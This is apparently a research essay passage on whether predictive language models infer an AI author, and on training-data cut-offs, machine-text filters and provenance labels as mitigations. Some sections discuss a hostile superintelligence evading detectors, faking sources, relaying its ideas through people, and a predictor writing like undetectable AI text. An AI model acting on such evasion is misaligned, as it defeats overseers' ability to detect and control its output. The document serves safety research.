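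Results have been mixed since 2024. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the early work. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models had some ability to distinguish their own outputs from those of other models and people, and became very good at it after further training. The better a model recognised its own answers, the more it tended to prefer them. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent ability, because models picked the answer that seemed best. Laine and colleagues found that only some models did clearly better than chance.

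*Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models mostly failed to recognise their own writing. It asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and most scored below 90%, the score a model would get by always answering no if it had written one text in ten. When asked which of the ten had written a text, the models did about as well as chance and rarely named themselves. This result is hard to interpret, because a model trained to avoid claiming authorship could recognise its text and still give the wrong answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) still describes whether models can recognise their own text as contested.

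A more direct method is to examine the model's internal representations. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open-weight models and found that 13 had internal representations that set their own messages apart from other text. When asked, six of the 13 did not recognise their own messages, and neither did any of the 12 models without such a representation. The models' predictions of the next token followed the representation. So a model's knowledge of which text is its own can affect what it writes next even if it does not recognise that text when asked.

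For a predictor, the most relevant comparison is between a base model and the assistant made from it. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the assistant version of Meta's Llama 3 8B could reliably distinguish its own outputs from human writing, while the base version could not. The evidence suggests that the assistant learned this from seeing its own outputs during post-training. The paper also found a direction in the assistant's activations linked to authorship. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that adjusting this direction could make the assistant claim or deny having written almost any text.

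This is only slightly reassuring about base models. Llama 3 8B is small and dates from 2024, when GPT-4o could hardly detect AI writing. Base models are also bad at answering questions, so a wrong answer may only show that the model didn't treat the question as a question. And to switch to predicting a different author, a model only needs to recognise that some machine wrote the text, not that it wrote the text itself.

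### What nobody has measured

Almost all of this evidence comes from asking assistants about authorship, whereas the risk concerns a base model that infers an author without being asked, while continuing a text. Desai and colleagues also let most of their models reason before answering, which a base model doesn't do when it simply continues a page.

There is still good reason to expect a model to infer machine authorship without being asked, since pretraining rewards it for learning which kinds of text machines write. This inference could appear as a shift in its predictions towards the vocabulary and sentence patterns of machine-written pages, and perhaps their typical errors, rather than as a statement like "an AI wrote this".

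### A test that uses the author line

A user can look for this inference in a base model by adding "This article was written by" to a text and reading the probabilities of what comes next. Hubinger and colleagues tried a version of this with text-davinci-002. They list related experiments as open problems, including testing how well models predict whether an AI wrote a text, and whether that changes when the AI is the model itself. A better version of their trial needs many texts, matched pairs and actual probabilities.

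1. Collect human articles that the model can't have seen, ideally ones written for the test. For each, have an AI write an article with the same headline, topic and length, and have the base model write another.
2. Insert the author line straight after the headline, then after 100 words, after 300 words and at the end, each time in a fresh copy.
3. At each point, record the probability of a fixed list of AI names, such as "an AI" and "ChatGPT", and of a fixed list of human ones, such as "a staff writer" and common first names.
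4. Divide the AI probability by the human one to get the odds, and compare the odds for the matched texts at the same point.
5. Repeat with several wordings of the author line, because a single phrase may have associations of its own.

Comparing matched texts avoids a problem with the 2023 transcript, where the line's position could have produced the answer. Suppose the AI names have 5% of the combined probability after the headline, 8% at the end of the human article and 40% at the end of the machine one, which gives odds of about 0.05, 0.09 and 0.67. The rise from 0.05 to 0.09 could come entirely from position. But the machine article's odds are 7.7 times the human article's at the same position, so that difference must come from the text. This factor of 7.7 is the model's own likelihood ratio for style, and a user can put it into the odds calculation.

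To test for quality, the user needs texts that get better while their style stays roughly the same. Chess is convenient because a list of moves contains no prose. The user could give the model unnamed games by club players, masters, world champions and engines, and ask who played each one. For written work, the user could take solutions to the same mathematical problem by a student, a professor and a leading specialist, and edit them into one plain style. Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's answers match how good people and AI systems currently are at each task. As quality rises, the model should assign a higher probability to an AI author in chess and a lower one in a field where the best people are still ahead.

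| Pattern | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The odds are the same for machine and human texts | The model doesn't use style to infer the author, or the author line fails to reveal that it does |
| The odds rise equally towards the end of both | The position of the line matters, and the text doesn't |
| The odds rise only for machine texts, and more as they get longer | The model infers an AI from style, so its own output could switch it partway through |
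| The odds rise for the model's own text but not for another AI's | The model recognises itself, which also raises the self-prediction problem |
| The odds rise with quality even when people wrote every text | The model treats excellence as a sign of AI, so a request for superhuman work is likely to imply an AI author |
| The odds fall as quality rises | The model treats excellence as human, at least up to the best work tested |

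Superhuman work is the hardest case to test, because people can't supply a matched human version of it. The user can only measure how the odds change as quality rises to that of the best human work, then extrapolate. Hubinger and colleagues suggest telling the model that something very advanced now exists, such as molecular nanotechnology, and seeing whether it attributes it to people or AI systems. This tests what the model infers from a description, without giving it any text to judge.

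The model might have learned that certain phrases precede an AI credit and otherwise continue the article as before, so a high probability for an AI name doesn't prove that its writing changes. The user should also give the model the same difficult problem after a human-written introduction and after a machine-written one with the same content, leave out the author line, and compare the solutions. If the solutions after the machine-written introduction contain more errors, or read more like an older assistant's, the inferred author is affecting the work.

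## Keeping machine-written text out of the training data

A predictor trained on little machine-written text has little basis for predicting an AI author. Developers can set a cut-off date and train only on text from before AI writing spread. They can also include newer text after removing whatever a detector flags as machine-written.

A cut-off date is better for extreme requests, because it lowers the malign floor, and for work that doesn't depend on recent knowledge. A filter is better when the work needs the last few years of research, software or news and the request is only slightly beyond what people can do.

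### What a cut-off date does to the malign floor

Hubinger and colleagues call training only on text from before a cut-off date "predicting the past". A predictor whose training data stops at the end of 2021 bases its estimate of whether a hostile AI already exists on text written before ChatGPT was released and before any AI agents had attacked a company. Its malign floor should be far lower than that of a predictor trained on news from 2026.

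If the floor falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and people had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the requested work, the probability of a hostile author falls from 91% to 9%. But an earlier cut-off also lowers the chance that people produced the work, because researchers knew less in 2021. If that chance falls to 1 in a million, a hostile author is 50% likely, and at 1 in 10 million the figure is back to 91%. An early cut-off therefore helps only if it lowers the chance of human success by a smaller factor than it lowers the floor.

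In Hubinger and colleagues' version, the predictor's training data ends at the cut-off, and it predicts forward from there, but no further than the real present. A user could ask a predictor with data up to 2021 for research from 2026. The floor would still come from 2021, though the predictor would add the chance that someone built a hostile AI in the five years since. An accurate prediction of 2026 would also mostly resemble work published since the cut-off. To get anything new, the user would have to describe research efforts that never happened, such as a large programme on a neglected problem. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the approach rules out many useful prompts and much of the available data, and that this could make it hard to compete with ordinary models.

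They also note that a predictor might take its own existence into account. It would then predict only pasts that lead to somebody building a powerful AI, which would undo some of the benefit.

Asking a current model to behave as if it were 2021 is no substitute for keeping machine-written text out of its training data. *ExAnte* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can answer as of a past date, found that with plain prompts, GPT-4o and Claude relied on later knowledge in about 87% of their responses. Explicit instructions helped both of them a lot on question answering, but Gemini Pro still used later knowledge about 90% of the time in most conditions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but an instruction doesn't remove what a model has learned from recent text about how common and capable AI systems are.

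### How much old text there is

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share of the web rose by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023, then climbed quickly. The end of 2022 is therefore a reasonable cut-off for the training data. The end of 2021 is more cautious, since models had written some web text before ChatGPT came out.

Researchers have already assembled large collections of older text. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an index of about 600 billion tokens from 14 sources, including scientific papers, Reddit, news, Wikipedia, code and general web pages. The researchers limited it to text from December 2022 or earlier wherever the source allowed. They built it to check whether phrases in AI writing occur in typical pretraining data, but the same sources would suit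 a developer who wants a mostly human corpus.

There is much more general web text. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English text from Common Crawl, contains 15 trillion tokens from 2013 to mid-2025. If its text were spread evenly over those years, about 10 trillion tokens would predate 2022. That is plenty for a small or medium-sized model, so most developers who excluded later text would lose more from missing recent knowledge than from having less data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building datasets now that are rich enough to train good models for years, but the knowledge in them would become outdated.

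### Models with a cut-off for each year

Most models with strict cut-off dates come from finance researchers. They want to test how well a model forecasts past events, and the test is invalid if its training data includes the outcomes.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of FineWeb in chronological order and saved a copy at the end of each year's text from 2013 to 2024. Over seven tests of common sense and comprehension, the 2024 copy averaged 58%, against 69% for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size with no date limit. It did about as well as Google's 1-billion-parameter version. The gap with Gemma-3-4B was small for choosing a plausible next event in an everyday scene and large for school science questions. These results are less favourable than the paper's conclusion that the date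 cut-off reduces performance very little.

Kelly and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which covers models with cut-offs back to 1999, is more cautious and acknowledges that a cut-off necessarily reduces performance.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training in chronological order, so that the model is always predicting text from later than anything it has read. This might teach it to predict the real future, but they worry that the skill might not extend to predictions years ahead, because each step covers only a short time.

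Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence about the effect of the date in *DatedGPT*, because they kept the amount of text constant. They trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and on about 100 billion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the 2013 model, whose original training text ended eleven years earlier, averaged 39.4% on a set of standard tests, 2.4 points below the 2024 model's 41.8%.

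That result is better evidence about general language skill than about knowledge. On MMLU, a test of academic subjects with four options per question, the models that Yan and colleagues report scored 23–24%, no better than guessing. Models this small have too little specialist knowledge to lose, so the experiment can't show how much a cut-off would harm a predictor strong enough to do research.

A compromise is to train on all the text but separate it by year. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained separate sub-models, called experts, on two-year slices of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system switches off every expert whose slice ends after that date and combines the rest. The best version reduced errors involving future knowledge by up to 15%, and it matched or beat the best single expert on general tests. Someone who wanted the model to predict human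 work could switch off the experts trained on text from after 2022 and leave them on for other tasks. Nobody has tested whether this makes the model less likely to predict an AI author.

### Models that have read only old books

Other researchers have used much earlier cut-offs. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model that they trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all from digitised books at Harvard. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a similar corpus in Polish and lists Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946.

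The table compares base models on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a plausible continuation of a scene, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Random guessing would score about 25% on either. The scores for the two historical models come from Luo and colleagues and the others from Kelly and colleagues, so small differences between the two sets of models mean little.

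| Model | Parameters | Training text | Latest text | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 36% | 43% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 50% | 56% |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion tokens | 2024 | 53% | 52% |
| Kelly and colleagues' largest | 4 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 2024 | 72% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | No date limit | No date limit | 76% | 82% |

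Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on FineWeb, with the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were similar on core language understanding and numeracy.

Scanning errors may explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate test, with the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

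A predictor of this kind has almost no basis for predicting an AI author, but it is nearly useless for modern work. Given examples of Python code, talkie could write only one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. These models are more useful for testing whether developers can keep later text out of the training data.

### How later text gets into old collections

So far nobody has completely kept later text out of training data meant to stop at an earlier date. Levine and colleagues attribute this to misdated files and to old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They removed documents with anachronistic phrases, but the finished model could still give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Luo and colleagues had to remove library ownership stamps, web addresses and the names of modern editors.

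To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues measured the surprise a model assigned to short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a description, in bits, divided by the description's length in bytes. If a model has a real cut-off, its surprise should be higher for events after that date. This was true of the historical models, while a modern model's surprise stayed comparatively flat. The test detects knowledge of later events, so it would miss a machine-written page about gardening.

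For a cut-off in 2021 or 2022, the main danger is old pages that someone has since changed. A page dated 2015 may have a paragraph that an AI added in 2024. Desai and colleagues found some web snippets from before 2022 with AI-written summaries attached in public collections of supposedly human text. They also suspected that some of the old text was machine-translated spam.

The remedy is to filter pages by crawl date, when a crawler saved the page, instead of by publication date. A copy saved in 2021 can't contain anything written in 2024. Yan and colleagues used crawl dates for this reason, although doing so wrongly excludes old pages that a crawler first saved after the cut-off. Kelly and colleagues describe the dates in FineWeb as publication dates, while Yan and colleagues, who used a subset of it, describe them as crawl dates, so a developer should check which they are before relying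 on them. For TiMaGPT, an earlier set of models trained on text up to fixed dates, the developers rebuilt Wikipedia articles from old revisions.

Machine text can also return after pretraining:

- **Transcription.** Modern AI transcription is more accurate on old scans, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts.
- **Retrieval.** *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) points out that a dated model protects a test only if the system that fetches its documents is dated too. A 2021 predictor that searches the 2026 web reads machine text in its prompt.
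- **Post-training.** Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it, and an earlier version came out of this writing in lists. Yan and colleagues had a 2026 model turn old documents into questions and answers. They allowed it to use only words from the source document and a fixed set of function words, which keeps out new facts but not an AI's choice of what to ask.

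Someone who wants a pure predictor can avoid the last problem by using the base model.

### What a filter leaves behind

Filtering out machine-written text keeps recent knowledge in the training data, and its supporters hope it will do more than lower the base rate of AI-written text. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model trained on a great deal of text about AI systems but none written by them. The best explanation of such data is that the collection process, the predictor's "camera", never picks up AI output. If the model learns this, it should go on predicting human text even when it has also learned that AI systems exist and write well. This approach depends on keeping discussion of AI in the data, unlike filters that remove it.

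The share of machine-written text left after filtering depends on the detector's error rates. If 24 of 100 pages are machine-written, a detector that catches 97% of machine text misses 0.72 of those pages on average. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of human text, it keeps 75.62 of the 76 human pages. The machine share of what remains is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 75.62), or about 0.9%. Desai and colleagues measured these rates for Gemini 4 Carbon on fully machine-written text and on new news articles. The best models caught only about 80% of human text that an AI had rewritten or polished. At that rate, 4.8 machine pages remain, or about 6% of the filtered text.

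The last two columns give the probability of an AI author for requests with the quality ratios used earlier.

| Filter | Machine share left | Likelihood ratio 10 | Likelihood ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 76% | 97% |
| Catches 80% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| Catches 97% | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

A good filter makes a large difference for moderately demanding requests but leaves the odds of an AI author close to even for the most demanding ones. AI systems may also have written more than 24% of the text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate of 31% for quality-filtered web text. At that share, about 8% of the remaining text would be AI-written after one filter and 1.3% after the other.

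The table assumes that the detector misses good and bad machine text equally often. It probably misses more of the good text, especially if a skilled person has revised it. If it catches 97% of machine text overall but only 70% of the machine-written pages that meet the standard a prompt describes, the probability of an AI author at a ratio of 10 rises from 9% to 49%. Developers should therefore measure a filter's sensitivity on the best machine text they can find.

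Machine text is harder to filter out in languages other than English. It appears on 17% of non-English pages, and a filter that caught only 36% of it, as Open Pangram did, would leave it on about 12% of the remaining pages.

Combining a date cutoff with filtering gives better numbers than either alone. If 80% of a corpus came from before 2022 and the other 20% was newer text filtered until only 0.9% of it was machine-written, the whole corpus would be about 0.2% machine-written, assuming the old pages were clean. Taking the newer pages from .edu sites, where only about 6% contain machine text, would reduce the machine-written share of those pages to 0.2% before mixing. The malign floor would still rise to present levels, because the newer pages describe present AI.

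### What filtering costs

At standard prices, Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to run GPT-6.1 Sol as a detector, and they put the cost of the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 at $376 per 1,000. Checking a billion documents would therefore cost $27 million or $376 million. Their documents averaged 751 words, so a billion of them hold roughly a trillion tokens, the amount that Kelly and colleagues used. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would cost about $400 million.

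A two-stage filter would be much cheaper. A developer could run a small open detector on its own hardware, as Visokay and colleagues did for 5.1 million pages, and send only the uncertain documents to the expensive model. If a tenth are uncertain, the expensive model would cost $2.7 million per billion documents filtered. But the filter would miss any machine-written page that the small detector confidently accepts, because that page would never reach the expensive model.

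Detection also has to come late in the process, after cheaper tests have removed most of the documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes starting from 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. Running a detector on all of them at $27 per 1,000 would cost about $6.8 billion.

### What developers of open corpora do

The tests that take less compute don't check for AI authorship. *Olmo 3*, whose web data runs to late 2024, lists steps that remove pages with banned words in their addresses, pages that are very short, very long or repetitive, pages with too few letters and digits, and pages that aren't in English. *AICC* (2025), on another large web corpus, lists duplicate removal, language identification, quality rules and blacklists for unsafe content. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model from July 2026, describes filters for language, low-information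 text and profanity. These steps date from a time when bad web text was mostly garbled, repetitive or in the wrong language, and fluent machine prose has none of these faults.

Even garbled machine text can pass the filters for training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of automatically generated pages. A Markov process writes the text, choosing each word based only on the few before it, so the result is nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls contained 36 of these pages between them, and one of the pages was in FineWeb, whose language filter had rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. The paper also found that 93.6% of the code from a tool called Poison Fountain passed the filters for a well-known code dataset, although an audit found defects in two-thirds of the code it checked. The paper recommends checking whether content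 is correct or where it came from.

One page in 36 is a low rate, and the maze pages are a tiny part of the web. But filters that had some chance of catching nonsense have little chance of catching a competent article by a chatbot. Unless a developer reports a separate step to remove machine-written text, it is safest to assume that the corpus has at least as large a share of it as the web it came from.

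### Synthetic training data

Many developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Microsoft trained its Phi series of small models in large part on textbook-style passages that larger models wrote, because such text is clean and covers what the developer wants to teach. Levine and colleagues mention synthetic data and distillation as reasons modern models resemble one another.

For a developer who wants a predictor of human work, adding synthetic documents undoes the filter. If 5% of the training tokens are synthetic, the machine-written share rises from the 0.9% that the filter left to nearly 6%. Developers choose synthetic documents for their quality, so the added text is among the high-quality documents, where machine text has the most influence. A predictor that recognises these documents as machine-written learns that clear, correct explanations of hard subjects often come from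 machines, and this association makes a request for excellent work risky.

Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI can remedy a bad alignment prior, but it also adds the kind of text that the filter is meant to remove. The documents that Tice and colleagues added made up about 1% of the training tokens, which would roughly double the machine text that a good filter leaves behind. A developer therefore has to choose between making an AI author unlikely and making it likely to be aligned. People could write the documents instead, but at about 5 billion tokens that would be very expensive. Another possibility is to label the documents as synthetic.

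### Model collapse

A separate reason to limit machine text is model collapse, the gradual loss of variety and quality when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. Shumailov and colleagues brought it to wide attention in 2024. A model learns from a finite sample, which may contain few or no examples of something rare. If 1 in 1,000 documents uses an unusual argument, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learns from such a sample may never produce the argument, and a later model that learns only from its output can't recover it. Small errors also accumulate from one generation to the next.

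Critics reply that the early experiments replaced human text with machine text in each generation, whereas developers mostly keep the old text and add to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models don't get steadily worse when text is added this way. People also choose which machine text to publish, so the worst output is less common online than in a random sample of model output. Tice and colleagues found that all of their models, including those trained on data with 1% synthetic text, did about equally well on capability tests.

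These replies are fairly convincing about capability, but they don't help with author inference. A developer who worries only about collapse can accept a few percent of machine text, and can accept more as AI writing improves. But better AI writing makes the author inference problem worse, because it strengthens the link between quality and AI authors. So a developer may have good commercial reasons to use a filter that is much too weak to prevent that problem.

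### Where the rule "never AI" breaks

Hubinger and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a filter would teach a predictor never to write as an AI.

The first problem is that some machine-written text may get through the filter. A billion-page corpus that is 0.9% machine-written still contains about 9 million such pages. The model would then probably learn that machine-written text is rare, rather than that it never appears. That still helps with ordinary requests, because it cuts the odds of an AI author by a factor of about 33.

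Filtering machine-written text out of the training data may do almost nothing to lower the probability that the predictor assigns to a hostile superintelligent author. Suppose the predictor learns that 3% of machine text gets past the filter. For an average AI author, it would multiply the probability by 0.03. But a system capable of faking journals and endorsements could also write prose that no detector flags, so a good predictor would expect its text to get through nearly every time and would leave its probability about the same. The predictor could rule out a hostile author only if it learned that machine text never gets through, and no existing detector filters well enough to produce training data that would teach it that.

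People can also pass on an AI's ideas in their own words. Hubinger and colleagues consider this perhaps the most serious objection, since a hostile superintelligence could get people to write what it wants. People already do this in ordinary settings, as when a student asks a chatbot for an argument and then writes the essay alone. A filter that checks only whether a person wrote the prose would accept that essay. Pangram 4.1 classified the prose as human in 96% of the 50 stories that people had retold from an AI's ideas, which was correct but would let those ideas into the training data. A developer could also filter on ideas. IdeaLens, a detector built for this, caught the AI's ideas in 68% of those stories, and the best general model caught them in 98%. Because of that model's cost, Desai and colleagues didn't run it on their full collection of about 36,000 documents.

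AI ideas relayed by people don't always harm the user's purpose. If people publish AI-found proofs in their own words, the predictor learns that people write such proofs, so it assigns a higher probability to a human author when the request is difficult. The output would still mix human and machine thinking in proportions nobody could determine.

Their remaining objection is that nobody knows what a model learns from filtered data, because several rules fit the same data. The model might learn that the collection process contains no AI text. It might instead learn that the process contains no text that looks like AI text, in which case a predictor that infers an AI author might write as one that escapes detection. It could also learn that machines write less than they do, and abandon that belief when the prompt contains a page of its own prose, which the filter would never have let through.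 These rules predict the same training data but differ when a user asks for superhuman work.

### An experiment that would test it

Tice and colleagues trained otherwise identical models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Researchers could test a filter the same way by varying the share of machine-written text instead. They could start with web pages saved before 2022 and add known amounts of machine-written text. Recent pages wouldn't work because nobody knows for certain which ones machines wrote.

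1. Add recent articles about AI, by writers known to have worked without it, so that every model reads that AI systems exist and write much of the web.
2. Replace 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 6% and 24% of the pages with machine-written ones on the same subjects.
3. Train at least three models for each share, so that chance differences between training runs become visible.
4. Measure the odds of an AI author with the author-line test, after human text, machine text and work of increasing quality.
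5. Give each model the same hard problems after a human-written and a machine-written introduction, and compare the solutions.

If the odds of an AI author fall in proportion to the share of machine-written text in the training data, the models have learned a base rate, and a filter lowers the odds as much as it lowers the share. If the odds drop sharply at 0% and stay near zero for work that no person could have produced, the models have learned that AI text never gets into the data. If the odds at 0% rise with the quality of the work, training on text about AI is enough to make a predictor expect an AI author, and even a perfect filter would fail. A further version could let through only machine text that a detector misses, and check whether the model writes like that text when asked for excellent work.

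Yan and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, for one round of pretraining. Fifteen models of that size would take about 30,000 hours, which a university group could afford. But models this small may be too weak to infer who wrote a text, so finding no difference between them would prove little. A useful first step would be to check that the 24% model expects an AI author more often than the 0% model does.

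It would be cheaper to start with models that anyone can download. The twelve DatedGPT models are the same size and were trained the same way, so a researcher could run the author-line test on their base versions and see whether the odds of an AI author rise for cut-offs after 2022. The later models were trained on both more machine-written text and more news about chatbots, so the researcher couldn't tell which of the two caused a rise. If there were no rise, either the cut-off date matters less than assumed, or models of this size don't infer authors.

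## Labelling training documents with their source, date and author

A filter that removes machine-written text also removes the information in it about new software, recent research or current events. Developers can instead keep the text and attach a provenance label with each document's source, date or kind of author. The predictor can then learn how human and machine documents differ, and a user who wants human work can put the human label on the request. Only the developers can attach a label to a training document, whereas anyone can type a name into a prompt or a byline.

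### The scheme from the 2023 paper

Hubinger and colleagues proposed labels mainly to solve a problem with dates. If a prompt contains an article dated 2050, a model may continue it with what someone today would publish under that date. If every training document is labelled with its true date and web address, a user can put 2050 in the label, where the model has never seen a false date. The user can also put a serious site's address in the label, which should make a parody less likely.

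Their preferred version, which they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, has four steps.

1. The developers add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one to open a label and one to close it.
2. Between these tokens they write the document's web address and date, in random order.
3. They insert the label at a random point in the document.
4. They train the model on the result, so that it learns to predict the label as well as the text.

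Because each label appears at a random position in its document, the model learns both to predict text from a given site and date and to predict the site and date from the text before the label. A user can therefore supply a label and let the model continue, or insert the label's opening token after any text and read the probabilities of different sources. The order of the date and address within the label also varies, so the user can supply the date and have the model predict the address, or the reverse.

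The scheme has no field for the kind of author, but developers could add one with values such as "human", "machine" and "unknown". Separate fields for who wrote the prose and who had the ideas would be better, because an AI may have written up a person's findings. The opening token would also give a cleaner version of the author-line test, because a label can appear anywhere in a document.

### Why the labels have to be honest

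A label doesn't guarantee a document's source, date or author because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, someone could fake it or attach the wrong one. They advise developers to commit in advance to making every label in the training data as accurate as they can, and to make that commitment as obvious to the model as possible. This is meant to stop the model from predicting that somebody deliberately mislabelled a document. They don't explain how to make the commitment obvious, but one way would be to publish the labelling rules and audits of the labels, and include both in the training data.

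This advice applies only to training. Users have to put false labels on their prompts, because a request for human work from 2030 carries a date that no real document has yet. Hubinger and colleagues think this is fine if the model has learned to predict only the data its training process collects, since prompts are not part of that process. But a model might instead learn to predict any data that looks like its training data, including users' prompts, and could then learn to expect false labels.

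### What labelled pretraining does

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trace experiments with labels to CTRL, a 2019 model by Keskar and colleagues. CTRL learned from documents with "control codes" in front, such as the site each document came from, and users steered its output by starting a prompt with a chosen code. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used a model to estimate how much people would like training text, and put the resulting score in front of the text. Starting a prompt with a high score then produced text that people preferred. A human-author label would work in much the same way, because the unwanted text stays in the training data and the label separates it from the rest.

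Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training they put each document's site name in front of it, and for the last 10%, the "cooldown", they left the names out. The model averaged 56.7% on ten tests, one point above a model trained on the same text without site names. A model trained without site names needed 240 billion tokens to do as well. The cooldown was essential, since a model that saw site names throughout training averaged only 50.3% when tested without them. The team ran each experiment only once.

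The site names also affected the model's output. On commonsense questions, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made its output less toxic. Made-up addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also helped, raising the average on the ten tests to 57.2%. The model therefore responds to labels it never saw in training, as it must when a user asks for a document that doesn't exist yet.

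Replacing each site name with a random string gave the same training benefit. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels speed up learning mainly by showing which documents belong together, so an author label could probably be an arbitrary token.

Other researchers have found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Only full web addresses sped up learning, and only on tests whose prompts included five worked examples. Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the gain. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from the cooldown method, possibly because they used different data and tests.

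*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, used the same size of model and tried more detailed labels, both before and after the text. The table gives average scores on nine tests. A model without labels averaged 46.7%.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Two-digit quality score | 47.3% | 46.8% |
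| Topic and format, from a fixed list | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

The differences are small, but the detailed labels did better than the coarse ones when they came before the text. A label with only the values "human" and "machine" is coarser than any of these, so developers shouldn't expect it to speed up training. Their reason for adding it would have to be safety or control.

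A label can still steer a model without speeding up its training. In the first study, coarse topic labels did nothing for learning, but giving the model the right topic at test time raised its average from 46.7% to 47.5%. Fan and colleagues also tried strengthening a label's effect with a formula:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The scores are the model's raw log-scale scores for each possible next token. Setting γ to 1 uses the label normally, and the researchers mostly used 1.5. If a label makes one word four times as likely relative to another, a γ of 1.5 makes it eight times as likely. Someone could strengthen a human label in this way, but Fan and colleagues note that the result no longer faithfully represents the model's probabilities, so the user would have less reason to treat the output as a prediction of what any author would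 write.

When researchers put a label before the text, they usually leave it out of the training objective, so the model learns to use labels but not to predict them. To answer when asked for a label, a model must also be trained to predict labels. Fan and colleagues did this with labels placed after the text, and the model then predicted two-digit quality scores very accurately. This supports the half of the 2023 scheme in which the user asks the model where a text came from.

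Labelling may also make a model better at inferring authors by itself. The follow-up study gave a simple classifier a model's internal representation of the first 100 tokens of an article, and tested whether it could identify which of 13 *Guardian* journalists was the author. The classifier did best with models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels, and worst with the model trained without labels. A predictor that infers authors better will follow a label indicating a human author more reliably, but it may also detect sooner that its own prose looks machine-written.

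Training with labels can make a predictor worse at continuing short prompts that have no label. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. After a five-symbol prompt without a label, a model trained without labels completed the string correctly 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels for the grammar on half of the strings never did. With a 25-symbol prompt, both were right more than 80% of the time. The model trained with labels had relied on them and had not learned to guess the grammar from a few symbols. If real text behaves the same way, users of a predictor trained with labels should always include a label with a short request.

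Labelling is also practical for large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source before each training document. They first trained the model to predict these labels too, but later stopped. A model that predicts a label before it has read any text can learn only how common each value is. If one label were the kind of author, training the model to predict it would directly teach the model how common AI authors are.

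### Labels for human and machine text

None of these pretraining experiments labelled documents by whether a person or a machine wrote them. The closest measurements come from machine translation. Developers of translation systems often have too few human-translated sentence pairs, so they take sentences that people wrote in the target language, machine-translate them back into the source language, and train on the resulting pairs. In 2019, Caswell and colleagues put a tag in front of each machine-made sentence. Sentences that users enter have no tag, so the system treats them as human writing.

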